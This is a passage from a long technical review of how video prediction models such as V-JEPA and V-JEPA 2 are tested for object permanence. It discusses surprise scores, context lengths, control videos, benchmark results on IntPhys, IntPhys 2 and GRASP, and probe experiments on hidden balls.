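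Comparing mean errors can also pick out the wrong video as impossible. If the errors are 1, 1, 2, 2 for the possible video and 1, 1, 0.8, 3 for the impossible one, the possible video has the higher mean (1.5 against 1.45), even though the impossible one has the higher maximum (3 against 2). This could happen when a moving ball fails to come out from behind a screen. The empty scene might be easier to predict than one with a rolling ball, and the low error on those frames could offset the high error caused by the ball's absence.

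Riochet and colleagues score a video by its least plausible moment, which is the same as using the maximum surprise. Garrido and colleagues found that the mean surprise worked better for pairs of videos and the maximum for single videos. With the maximum, the scores for the permanence videos were about 0.61 and 0.58, a wider gap than with the mean.

Testers also have to decide which parts of the picture to include when they measure surprise. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible, and compared the surprise there with the average over the whole prediction. For a V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on video from children's head-mounted cameras, the choice of score changed the result on 43 of 150 pairs. That model got fewer than half the pairs right by either score, so the disagreement may be mostly noise. A more worrying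 result came from a model trained on similar video, which got about 80% of continuity pairs right when scored over the whole prediction, but 54% when scored only where the violation appeared. Much of its apparent success must have come from differences elsewhere.

### How much the model sees before it predicts

Video models usually process a short window of frames. The tester divides each window into a context, which the model receives, and a target, which it predicts, then slides the window along the video. If the ball is behind the screen for longer than the window lasts, no window includes both the ball before it was hidden and the reveal, so the model can't connect them. It then fails because its window is too short, whether or not it could keep track of the ball with a longer one.

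*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, with more realistic scenes and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Bordes and colleagues found that some models did best with windows of less than three seconds, which made most of the test impossible for them. But a long context can also cause trouble, because the first prediction then comes late and may miss the event. They therefore start each video with a short context and let it grow.

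Garrido and colleagues tried several context lengths and generally reported the best one for each physical principle. V-JEPA did well when it predicted 14 frames from a context of two. They suggest that a forecast made while the ball is visible may still include the ball later, whereas a model may not predict the ball's return if the ball is already out of sight in the context. If so, success with a short context is evidence that the model forecasts well from a visible object, but only weak evidence that it keeps track of an object once it is hidden.

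Choosing the best setting also inflates the score, as Bordes and colleagues warn. A model guessing on 60 pairs at each of five independent settings would have a best accuracy of between 57% and 58% on average. In practice, the settings are tested on the same videos and the model tends to make the same mistakes at each one, so the inflation is usually smaller. V-JEPA's accuracy stayed above chance when Garrido and colleagues used the same context length throughout.

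The choice can also change which model looks better. Xie and Alanwar trained some versions of V-JEPA 2 on scenes where nothing moved and others on scenes where every object jumped to a random place in each frame. With two context frames, the versions trained on still scenes scored 5.1 points higher on IntPhys. When Xie and Alanwar instead took the lowest surprise over several context lengths, the two groups scored about the same.

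### What two videos can have in common

The simplest pair of videos is identical until the reveal. A ball goes behind a screen, and the screen drops to show either the ball or a bare table. The model's prediction just before the reveal is therefore the same, and the test compares it with each ending. However, one ending may be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to memory. Xie and Alanwar found that the codes for a ball were generally less predictable to Cosmos than the codes for the inside of an empty box, which biased the raw comparison towards "no ball".

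To remove this bias, a tester can add the control mentioned earlier, which compares videos that end the same way but begin differently. In an IntPhys set, two of the videos show the same raised screen and then a single object, but one began with one object and the other with two. Any difference in the model's surprise at the reveal must come from the earlier frames. It might still come from something incidental, such as a busier scene, so the full set of four videos is more convincing than either pair alone.

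A tester can also keep the hidden fact the same and change the picture. The ball might be behind a red screen on a table or behind a wall in a car park, and the model should expect it to be there in both cases. Bordes and colleagues include a small set of events recorded three times, with slight differences such as moving clouds. They count a model as correct only if it is right all three times, which independent guesses would achieve 12.5% of the time. A model that passes one version and fails another is probably responding to details of the picture.

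### Differences that no model could detect

Some differences between hidden states cannot be tested. Suppose that in one world the ball is still behind the screen, and in another someone has silently taken it from the back. If the frames up to time t and the model's actions are the same in both worlds, the model has the same history h_t. Its output depends only on this history and perhaps on some internal randomness, so it gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds. This holds for every model, including a perfect reasoner, whose belief p(s_t | h_t) depends on the same history.

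If a tester demands "there" in the first world and "gone" in the second, no model can do better than 50% on average. For the test to measure anything, the hidden difference has to affect what the model observes. This can happen in three ways:

- Earlier evidence, such as a hand reaching behind the screen and coming back with the ball. The histories now differ, so a model should hold different expectations before the screen drops.
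- An action, such as pushing the screen back until it touches something. The tester can ask the model to predict the result, or let it act and see whether it updates its belief.
- A later reveal. This cannot help the model know in advance which world it is in, but it lets the tester measure how well each ending fits what the model expected.

Most violation-of-expectation tests rely on revealing what was hidden. A model that has kept track of the ball should then be surprised by the "impossible" ending, like the adult in the opening scene.

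### Controls

A sound test needs comparisons that show what a model would score without keeping track of anything. One such comparison is with an untrained network, whose weights are random. Garrido and colleagues tested 20 of these, which got about 51% of the IntPhys permanence pairs right. On GRASP, another benchmark, they averaged 58% on pairs testing whether unsupported objects fall. GRASP's designers meant its videos to be judged one at a time, and the pairs apparently contained visual differences that even random features could pick up. On such a test, a trained model has to beat the untrained networks, not just 50%.

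Another control never shows the object. In Xie and Alanwar's version, a box closes without ever having held a ball. If a model still favors the ending with a ball, the scoring is biased towards "present", and researchers have to measure any apparent memory against that bias.

The model might also expect a ball just because one appeared somewhere in the video. To check for this, Xie and Alanwar show it a video in which a ball leaves the frame as the box closes. This video contains a ball, but nothing suggests that the ball is in the box. Cosmos appeared to remember a ball carried in a moving box until Xie and Alanwar compared that result with this control.

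The last control is the copier described earlier, which would also pass the static scenes of IntPhys. To tell a model apart from the copier, the tester has to make the last view of the ball out of date, for example by letting the ball keep rolling behind the screen or by moving the box that contains it.

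## Are video predictors surprised when a hidden object breaks the rules?

The best-known evidence that video predictors are surprised comes from V-JEPA, Meta's feature-predicting model. On IntPhys, its surprise score was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. On IntPhys 2, which Meta researchers built after models had nearly solved the original, V-JEPA and its successor do little better than guessing. Most of the debate about these models is about why the two results differ so much.

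### How V-JEPA learns from masked video

V-JEPA learns from ordinary video without labels. Each training clip has 16 frames and lasts about three seconds. The training program divides the clip into patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides most of them. It hides the same areas of the picture throughout the clip, so the model cannot fill a gap by copying from a neighbouring frame.

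The encoder, f, receives only the remaining patches, while a second encoder, g, receives the whole clip. Training adjusts f and the predictor, p, to reduce the same kind of error that later serves as the surprise score:

‖ p(f(visible patches)) − g(whole clip), at the hidden patches ‖₁.

The second encoder does not learn from this error directly. Its weights follow those of f slowly, according to

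new g = α × old g + (1 − α) × f,

where α starts at 0.998 and rises to 1. This helps to stop the two encoders from settling on the same constant output for every clip, which would bring the error to zero without the model learning anything.

The usual argument for predicting features rather than pixels is that an encoder can leave out unpredictable details. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* gives the example of a suburban street, where a model that predicts pixels may focus on moving leaves and miss the colour of the traffic light.

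Nothing in this procedure is specific to objects, but the masks create something like a hidden-object problem. If a ball rolls across a masked area, the visible parts of the video show it entering on one side and leaving on the other. To predict the features in between, the model has to infer that a ball was there. It probably learns less from a real screen, because a patch of screen looks the same whatever is behind it.

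The surprise test requires V-JEPA to predict later frames from earlier ones. Its training doesn't include this task, because the masks cover areas of the picture rather than future frames. When Garrido and colleagues trained a version to also predict the last quarter of each clip, it did slightly worse on IntPhys.

### Scores on three benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on the public part of IntPhys and on two larger benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel-lab. GRASP has about 4,000 simulated videos covering ten physical principles, while InfLevel-lab has a similar number of videos of real objects, covering three principles. The largest V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, and it was the only model that clearly beat untrained networks on all three benchmarks.

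The other models, VideoMAEv2, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only slightly above the untrained networks. VideoMAEv2 predicts pixels, while Qwen2-VL and Gemini are multimodal language models that take in video and answer in text. The language models have no prediction error to measure, so the researchers showed them both videos of a pair and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini declined to choose in 10–15% of cases, which counted as errors. Guessing in those cases would have added five to seven points to its score, but it would still have been far behind V-JEPA on IntPhys.

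To test object permanence, the researchers trained a mid-sized V-JEPA five times and compared the resulting networks with 20 untrained ones. The table gives the average percentage of pairs each group got right, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

| Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 85.7 (7.6) | 51.4 (1.0) |
| GRASP | 70.7 (7.8) | 54.1 (5.9) |
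| InfLevel-lab | 72.1 (2.9) | 52.5 (3.5) |

All three differences are statistically significant, so training on natural video helped these models on permanence tests. But two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by ten points on IntPhys or GRASP, so a gap of a few points between two models that were each trained once means little.

The same models did not significantly beat untrained networks on solidity. On InfLevel-lab, this may be because V-JEPA's window is too short to include an earlier clip that the solidity and gravity tests depend on. The clip shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. These two tests also lower the 62% average. GRASP has no such earlier clip, and V-JEPA showed no significant gain on solidity or collisions there either. The solidity results matter for the comparison with infants because the rotating-screen experiment requires both permanence and solidity.

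Garrido and colleagues also report that V-JEPA equals or beats people on the private IntPhys test set, which has 3,600 videos for each principle. When a permanence violation happened behind a screen, the largest V-JEPA got 0.6% of pairs wrong, against 15% for people. The gap almost disappears when the model judges one video at a time, as the people did, with an error rate of 28% for the largest V-JEPA and 30% for people. The mid-sized model got 1.8% of pairs wrong, but its error rate on single videos was at least 42%, where guessing gives 50%.

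### How much depends on data, size and settings?

V-JEPA's scores depended heavily on the kind of video it learned from. Garrido and colleagues trained the mid-sized model on one collection at a time. It scored best when trained on HowTo100M's tutorial videos, on subjects such as cooking, and lower when trained on clips of named activities such as kayaking. It scored close to chance when trained on Something-Something, a collection of clips a few seconds long that show people handling objects. This is odd, because one of that collection's categories, "Uncovering something", might seem ideal for learning that covered objects still exist.

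The number of different videos mattered less. Trained on 128 hours of HowTo100M, a thousandth of the collection, V-JEPA still got over 70% of IntPhys pairs right on every principle. But the researchers kept the amount of training constant, so the model went over those 128 hours about 2,000 times and processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. Larger models tended to do better, but one with 115 million parameters, small by current standards, still scored over 85%. Hiding patches at random instead of in large blocks lowered accuracy by about five points on IntPhys and about 20 on ordinary video classification.

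The published scores are also higher because the researchers picked the best context length for each model and principle. They found that using one length throughout lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly, but a later result suggests that the drop on GRASP can be large. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA got 50.7% of GRASP pairs right with a fixed context of two frames, which is no better than guessing. The two studies may have used different sizes of V-JEPA, and the later one counts ties as errors, so context length might not explain the whole difference from 66%. In the original study, though, context length affected scores most on GRASP, even for untrained networks. The IntPhys result is much more stable.

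### A harder benchmark

IntPhys 2, by Bordes and colleagues, keeps the four-video design of IntPhys but changes almost everything else. The scenes are close to photorealistic, with moving shadows and detailed backgrounds. In every test, something goes out of view, either because an object covers it or because the camera turns away and comes back. The videos test permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure).

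In one solidity set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course. Otherwise, it should carry straight on. The impossible videos swap these two endings.

The benchmark's main part has 1,012 videos in 253 sets of four. Meta keeps the answers to another 344 held-out videos private. The only way to get a score on these is through Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*.

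| Model | Output | Original IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | features | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | features | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | compressed video | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | text | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | ratings | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

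Random guessing on the main part's 506 pairs would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of tests. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, so it is probably a little better than guessing, although that score is the best of about a dozen settings. V-JEPA's score is within the guessing range. On the held-out part, which has 172 pairs, the range is about 43% to 57%, and all four predictive models fall inside it. People did much better, even though their task was harder because they rated one video at a time. The table gives the majority verdict of three raters.

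On the original IntPhys, Cosmos got 85% of pairs right, although Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel predictors because its compressed codes are designed for reconstructing video. So the earlier contrast between feature prediction and pixel prediction was partly a contrast between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2, which were also trained on different data. V-JEPA 2 scored 11 points lower than V-JEPA, even though it was trained on about ten times as many videos.

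The drop on IntPhys 2 is more likely to come from how long objects stay hidden than from camera movement. Quentin Garrido told Quanta Magazine that V-JEPA 2 can handle only a few seconds of video and does not retain anything longer. Predictive models were close to chance even when the camera stayed still, and both versions of V-JEPA did slightly better when it moved.

A short window cannot be the whole explanation, because the multimodal language models received frames from the entire video and did no better. Most of them got worse when Bordes and colleagues gave them more frames. Permanence was the easiest principle for both models and people. V-JEPA got 63% of the permanence pairs right with a fixed camera and 68% with a moving one, so some of its performance on IntPhys may carry over. But these subsets are small, and the researchers chose the best settings for each separately.

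### Where the benchmark stands in late 2026

Newer models have not closed the gap. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent open multimodal models on IntPhys 2, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. When asked directly whether a video was possible, the models were right 48–50% of the time. One of them, LLaVA-OneVision-2, called nearly everything possible. Wang and colleagues think such models lean towards "possible" because almost all their training videos show possible events. Giving the models a description of the scene and physical rules from similar videos raised accuracy to 50–54%.

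These are not the strongest models of 2026. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tests Gemini 4 Argon, which is closer to the frontier. The paper's benchmark, IntPhys-X, requires a model to match sounds with the events that made them. Gemini averaged 65.3% in the simpler scenarios, almost the same as the researchers' own much more specialised model (65.5%), while people scored 84–99% depending on the scenario. IntPhys-X does not test memory for hidden objects, so this result is only indirect evidence about IntPhys 2, but it shows that even a leading model is still far behind people in physical understanding.

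Other studies train a probe, a small readout, to tell possible from impossible videos using a model's features instead of its prediction error. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes were about 55% to 68% accurate on IntPhys 2 for every model tested, with video generators roughly level with V-JEPA 2. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports 58% accuracy for a simple linear probe on the largest V-JEPA 2 and 49% for one on VideoMAEv2. The same kind of probe on V-JEPA 2 was 98% accurate at identifying which of four colour and brightness treatments a video had received. V-JEPA 2's features therefore carry some information about whether an event is possible, but it is much harder to read out than the video's appearance.

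V-JEPA 2.1, Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2, does not look like an improvement in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026). With a probe that could combine information across time, it scored 61% on IntPhys 2, compared with 78% for V-JEPA 2 and 76% for VideoMAE. The scores are all multiples of 1/51, so the gap between the two V-JEPA models is probably nine test cases. The scoring must be stricter than ordinary pairwise accuracy, because V-JEPA 2 fell to 18% when the probe received a single frame. A more informative test shuffled the frames, which cut V-JEPA 2's score by 24 points but left V-JEPA 2.1's unchanged. The newer model's result therefore did not depend on the order of events, which matters for object permanence because a ball that rolls behind a screen and then fails to appear is a different event from an empty table followed by a ball.

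None of these results comes close to the 96% that people scored on IntPhys 2.

### Physics or unusual motion?

V-JEPA could score well on IntPhys without understanding object permanence, because an object that vanishes or jumps produces a sudden change of a kind that is rare in natural video, and that change alone could surprise the model. In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate this kind of surprise from a grasp of the physics. They flipped videos or played them backwards, which keeps the overall statistics of motion the same. A possible event is still possible in a mirror image, but it becomes impossible if the change makes a ball fall upwards.

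| Change to the video | Still possible? | V-JEPA surprised on GRASP? | V-JEPA surprised on IntPhys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | yes | no | yes |
| Upside-down flip | not if gravity matters | yes | no |
| Played backwards | not if gravity or momentum matters | yes | no |

On GRASP, V-JEPA behaved as a model that had learned about gravity and inertia should. On IntPhys, where it scores 98%, it showed the reverse pattern. Its surprise at mirror images is especially strange because its training program randomly flips clips from left to right, so mirrored scenes should be as familiar to it as ordinary ones. Something about the layout of the IntPhys scenes seems to affect the score.

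This is a good reason to distrust V-JEPA's surprise score as a general measure of physical plausibility, but a weaker reason to doubt the permanence result. Flips and reversals test gravity and momentum. A video of a screen rising in front of a stationary ball and then dropping is just as possible in reverse, so a model should not be surprised by the reversed version. A lack of surprise at an upside-down room is harder to excuse. Unusual motion also cannot explain how V-JEPA detects a change that happens behind a screen, because no frame shows sudden motion and the four-video sets balance the visible endings. To get these pairs right, the model must use information from before the object was hidden.

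That information could still be just a copy of the last view. Xie and Alanwar also found that IntPhys scores can rise without a matching improvement in a model's predictions about a hidden object. The pairwise result is evidence that models represent a hidden object as staying in place for a second or two, which is much less than understanding object permanence.

Hristov and colleagues found a clearer case in which a model's surprise did not match what is physically possible. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. The ball should stop at the platform and fall through the gap, but V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings. The model therefore seemed to understand support when there was a gap, but seemed to expect the ball to pass through the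 platform when there was one.

The researchers then set a single error threshold for calling a video impossible. This threshold correctly classified 81% of the videos with a gap and 27% of those with a platform, an average of 54%. Given the design of IntPhys, this is almost exactly the result to expect from a system that responds only to the ending. V-JEPA 2 may simply be better at predicting that a falling ball will keep falling. Since the platform and the gap were both in view, the failure concerns solidity and support, not memory, which is consistent with the weak solidity scores on GRASP.

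Changes unrelated to physics also affected the score. In another experiment, Hristov and colleagues replaced short clips with a single repeated frame, so nothing happened that could break a rule. V-JEPA 2's error was usually higher for the frozen version. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error on average.

### Training on a child's view of the world

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether V-JEPA would do better with the kind of video that infants see instead of edited tutorials. They used SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Su and colleagues put this at 0.01% of the video used to train the largest models, but their own figure of 1.73 million hours for V-JEPA 2 makes it about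 0.03%.

| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours | 52 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53 |
| V-JEPA | HowTo100M, 128 hours | 54 |

The child's-eye model roughly matched a model trained on thousands of times more data, but all four models scored close to chance. When every model does this badly, the test can't show whether one kind of training is better than another, so the study doesn't tell us whether models learn efficiently from child's-eye video. The V-JEPA 2 score is also more than five points below the one Bordes and colleagues report, which suggests how much the choice of settings matters for scores near chance.

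The original IntPhys benchmark is easier and more useful here, because some models pass it. Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView, which has about 868 hours of video from children's head-mounted cameras. The model's accuracy on IntPhys rose from about 50% before training to the mid-50s at the end, well below the larger V-JEPA models. An earlier model trained on 128 hours of tutorial videos had scored over 70%. On Physical Concepts, a set of videos from later work by Piloto and colleagues, Xu and Cai's model stayed near 50%.

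The child's-eye video may not be the cause of this, because the models also differed greatly in how long they trained. The tutorial model processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. The BabyView model processed about 1,500 hours, roughly 175 times less, and the SAYCam model only about 260 hours. The BabyView model was also smaller. We can't tell from these studies whether child's-eye video is a worse source or whether the models needed more time with it. Training a V-JEPA on BabyView for the equivalent of 30 years would help settle this.

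### Does V-JEPA show that innate knowledge is unnecessary?

Many developmental psychologists, including Spelke, hold that humans have core knowledge, meaning innate or very early systems for representing basic features of the world such as objects, space and number. Some AI researchers built similar knowledge into their models by giving them ready-made representations of objects. Garrido and colleagues conclude from V-JEPA's success that deep learning systems don't need these representations. Results from an earlier system by Riochet's group, which worked with outlines of the objects in each scene, support this conclusion. It got 19% of the hidden permanence pairs wrong on the IntPhys test set, while the largest V-JEPA got 0.6% wrong.

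A critic can object that V-JEPA has not acquired core knowledge, because it does poorly on solidity, which is as central to that knowledge as permanence, and almost fails IntPhys 2. Garrido and colleagues reply that collisions and similar interactions may be too rare in the training videos, and that the model has a short memory and cannot act on anything. On this view, better data and longer windows would fix the problem without any built-in concept of an object. That prediction may be right, but V-JEPA 2 had far more data and did not do much better, although its window is still only a few seconds long.

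Another objection is that no infant learns from years of cooking tutorials, in which adults have already chosen what to film and where to point the camera. The reply is that 128 hours of unique video, far less than an infant sees in its first months, were enough for the model to learn from. But the model saw those hours 2,000 times over, which no infant does, and the child's-eye studies have so far failed to reproduce the result. Su and colleagues suggest that vision alone may not be enough, and that children may learn physics partly by connecting what they see with their own movements. They also accept that SAYCam covers much less than a child sees, so their result doesn't rule out learning from sight alone.

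Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Quanta Magazine that V-JEPA is on the right track as a model of how brains learn but lacks a proper way to represent uncertainty. The IntPhys tests may not require this, since a hidden object in those scenes should always still be there. It would matter more in ordinary life, where someone may have taken a hidden object away.

Even if V-JEPA had passed every test, that would show only that a system can learn permanence from video. Infants might still acquire it another way. Micha Heilbron, a cognitive scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, calling it compelling that such knowledge can be learned at all without innate assumptions. The IntPhys results support that claim fairly well for permanence in short, simple scenes, but not yet for solidity or for objects that stay hidden longer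 than a few seconds.

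## What does a predictor keep of an object once it is hidden?

A surprise score usually covers the whole picture, so it can change for reasons unrelated to a hidden ball. A more direct approach is to examine what the model predicts for the place where the ball should be. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) did this for V-JEPA, which they introduced in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*. They trained a second network to turn V-JEPA's predicted features into pictures, which they inspected by eye. They reported that some of the pictures showed an understanding of object permanence, because objects stayed consistent after something had partly covered them.

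Xie and Alanwar developed a way to measure what a predictor keeps of an object that is completely hidden. In most of their tests with a moving ball, V-JEPA 2 lost the ball within about a quarter of a second, and its prediction for the ball's location then looked more like empty background.

### Two worlds, one prediction

The scenes are simple computer drawings. A ball moves at constant speed along a horizontal line while up to four rectangles drift above it. Each scene has two worlds, which are identical in every pixel until halfway through the clip. The ball then continues in one and vanishes in the other, and the worlds differ only in the band along which the ball travels.

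No screen comes up to cover the ball. The researchers hide it by deleting the band from the model's input from the moment of the split. The test then has four steps:

1. The encoder turns the visible part of the clip into features. This part includes about half a second of the moving ball, and then everything except the band.
2. The predictor estimates the features of the missing band.
3. The encoder processes each world in full, which gives the true features of the band with the ball and without it.
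4. A program checks which set of true features is nearer to the prediction at the place where the ball should be.

The model counts as keeping the ball if its prediction is closer to the world with the ball than to the one without it. Each V-JEPA 2 feature covers two frames, so at 7.5 frames per second the test gives one result every 0.27 seconds. Xie and Alanwar used 60 scenes, with balls from 8 to 64 pixels wide, and report the share of scenes in which the model kept the ball. They call this share a belief, but it is not a probability the model assigns. When the share is near 50%, its margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

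An either-or answer leaves out how close the choice was, so they also calculate a signed distance,

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁,

where ẑ is the prediction and the two z's are the true features of the band. The top line is the surprise at the world without the ball minus the surprise at the world with it, measured only in the hidden region. The result is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the world with the ball, −1 if it exactly matches the other world, and 0 if it is equally far from both.

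Errors unrelated to the ball can pull e towards zero. Suppose there are only two features, which are (0, 0) without the ball and (1, 1) with it, and the model predicts (4, −2). The average is 1, as it should be with the ball there, but the errors of +3 and −3 put the prediction 6 units from both worlds, so e is 0. A second measure avoids this by projecting the prediction onto the straight line between the worlds:

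α = (ẑ − z_absent) · (z_present − z_absent) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖².

Here α is 1, which is the value for the world with the ball, while the world without it has a value of 0.

This precaution matters for V-JEPA 2 in particular. *The JEPA Predictor* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) found that the model's predictions for masked parts of still images helped to identify what the images showed, even though the predictions were far from the encoder's features. A rule based only on distance could therefore miss information that the prediction contains.

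Xie and Alanwar compare the scores with three controls introduced earlier: scenes that never had a ball (never shown), scenes where the ball leaves the picture just as the band disappears (exit), and a copy of the features from the last moment the ball was visible.

### A quarter of a second

Xie and Alanwar tested three sizes of Meta's V-JEPA 2, from smallest to largest: ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which each one kept the ball. The control results are for ViT-H.

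| Ball | Model or control | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | ViT-L | 58 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Moving | ViT-H | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Moving | ViT-g | 98 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Moving | never shown | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Moving | copy of last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 |
| Stationary | ViT-L | 95 | 25 | 23 | 12 |
| Stationary | ViT-H | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 |
| Stationary | ViT-g | 100 | 12 | 27 | 3 |
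| Stationary | never shown | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Stationary | copy of last view | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 |

ViT-H kept a moving ball in 92% of scenes at first and in none 0.27 seconds later. It did better with a stationary ball, which it kept in 41% of scenes on average from 0.53 seconds onwards. ViT-L averaged 16%, and ViT-g, the largest model, did worst at 13%. All three did far worse than the copied view. The scores at 0 seconds are less informative, because the models often predicted something ball-like even when there had never been a ball.

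The model may still have represented the ball as present, but with an uncertain location. V-JEPA 2 is trained to minimise absolute error, so an ideal version would predict whatever is most likely at each place. If the ball were equally likely to be in any of three separate places, each would be empty with probability two-thirds, and the best prediction would be background in all three. The prediction could therefore omit the ball everywhere even if the model represented its existence as certain.

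That explanation does not fit the results. The ball travels only about 6 pixels in 0.27 seconds, so the largest ball, which is 64 pixels wide, would cover nearly the same area at any plausible speed. If the explanation were right, ViT-H should have kept large balls longer than small ones. But from 0.53 seconds onwards, it kept the largest moving balls in 2% of scenes and the smallest in 3%.

The number of frames that pass does not fully explain the time limit. At both 15 and 30 frames per second, ViT-H kept the ball in half of the scenes at 0.27 seconds, which is somewhat longer than at the original frame rate but still brief.

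These results are for the predictor from V-JEPA 2's original training. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) also describes V-JEPA 2-AC, which combines the same encoder with a new predictor, trained on less than 62 hours of robot video, for planning a robot arm's movements. Nobody has yet run the two-world test on the new predictor, so it may keep information about hidden objects for a longer or shorter time than the original one.

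### When most of the picture is missing

The test also differs from V-JEPA 2's training. In training, the masks cover the same areas in every frame and hide about 90% of the picture. In the test, the band is missing only after the split, and the rest of the picture is visible. A model might fail simply because this masking is unfamiliar.

Xie and Alanwar masked a block of the ball's path in every frame and let the ball roll towards it in full view for 2.1 seconds. Seeing the ball approach helped the models a little. In the second time step after the ball entered the block, ViT-H kept it in 52% of scenes, ViT-g in 33% and ViT-L in 8%. After that, all three kept it in 30% of scenes or fewer.

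A follow-up test also hid a random 90% of the rest of the picture but left the ball's approach visible. ViT-H now kept the ball in 87–100% of scenes up to 1.1 seconds, after which the share fell to 27%. In the control where the ball was never shown, the share was high in the first time step, at 70%, but only 2% afterwards. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds.

ViT-H can continue a hidden ball's motion for about a second, but it seems to do so only when it has little other visual information. In ordinary use and in benchmarks such as IntPhys, the model receives the whole picture, so the quarter-second result is probably more relevant in practice.

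Xie and Alanwar suggest that the training masks are responsible. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) used masks of the same kind to stop a model from copying between frames. But the model can still use the patches beside the gap in the same frame. If there is background on both sides, the model can guess background for the middle and usually be right, without remembering anything.

A further experiment fits this idea. The researchers made the band visible again in the last four frames, with the ball in it. V-JEPA 2 receives the whole clip at once, so it could use the frames on both sides of the gap to infer that the ball had been there throughout. Yet for ViT-H, the ball's return raised the score from 0% to 15% at the adjacent time step and had little effect on the prediction for the rest of the gap.

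Other results suggest that the masks are not the only cause. When the researchers trained the ViT-H predictor further on drawn scenes, using only masks that cover the same area in every frame, it kept a moving ball for 1.6 seconds. Similar training on natural video also helped. The original training differed from this further training in clip length, number of clips and other respects, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences. Xie and Alanwar therefore present the effect of the masks as a hypothesis.

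In *HERA*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2026) also suspect that V-JEPA 2's predictor relies too much on recent context. But adding a memory module raised the model's IntPhys 2 score only from 52.6% to 54.4%, a gain of nine pairs out of 506.

### A trace of the ball

The fall from 92% to 0% makes the change look more sudden than it was. Over the same 0.27 seconds, ViT-H's signed distance moved only from +0.014 to −0.030. The control in which no ball was ever shown was at −0.094, so the prediction was still closer to containing a ball than the control was. This difference from the control lasted to the end of the clip.

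The projection α shows the trace more clearly. At 0.53 seconds, α was 0.43 for the prediction of a moving ball, 0.14 for the never-shown control, and 0.87 for a copy of the last view, so the prediction was about 40% of the way from the control to the copy. By 2.93 seconds, the prediction's α had fallen to 0.33. The exit control scored about the same as the never-shown control, so the trace depended on where the ball should have been and not merely on a ball having appeared earlier.

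For a stationary ball, α stayed between 0.44 and 0.57, close to the midpoint between the two worlds. A small difference was therefore enough to change the result, which explains why ViT-H kept the ball in some scenes and lost it in others.

An α of 0.43 shows that some information about the ball survives, but not how confident the model is that the ball is there. It can't be read as a 43% belief, because an ideal predictor trained on absolute error would have an α near 0 or 1. The researchers also have not tested their measures on a model whose correct probabilities are known.

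### The box and its contents

If only a trace of the hidden ball remains, where did the rest of the information go? The encoder's features do capture a ball in plain view, since a simple probe trained on them detected it with 100% accuracy, even when it was only 8 pixels wide.

Xie and Alanwar then had an opaque box close over the ball. In one version, the box then moved along the ball's path. Using only the features of the closed box, a probe classified whether the ball was inside with 91–100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes a window of about four seconds at once, so its features for the closed box can draw directly on earlier frames that show the ball going in, which is not quite memory in the ordinary sense. Once those frames are outside the window, the information may be lost.

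The predictor had access to the same window. The researchers opened the box after various delays, masked its interior and checked what the model predicted there. When the box had moved, ViT-H predicted the ball in 5% of scenes after 0.53 seconds, 2% after 1.07 seconds and none at longer delays. When the box had stayed still, the figures ranged from 3% to 17%.

This comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because only the encoder had the help of a trained probe. The researchers therefore applied a probe trained on the encoder's features to the predictor's output for the inside of the moving box. The probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none at longer delays.

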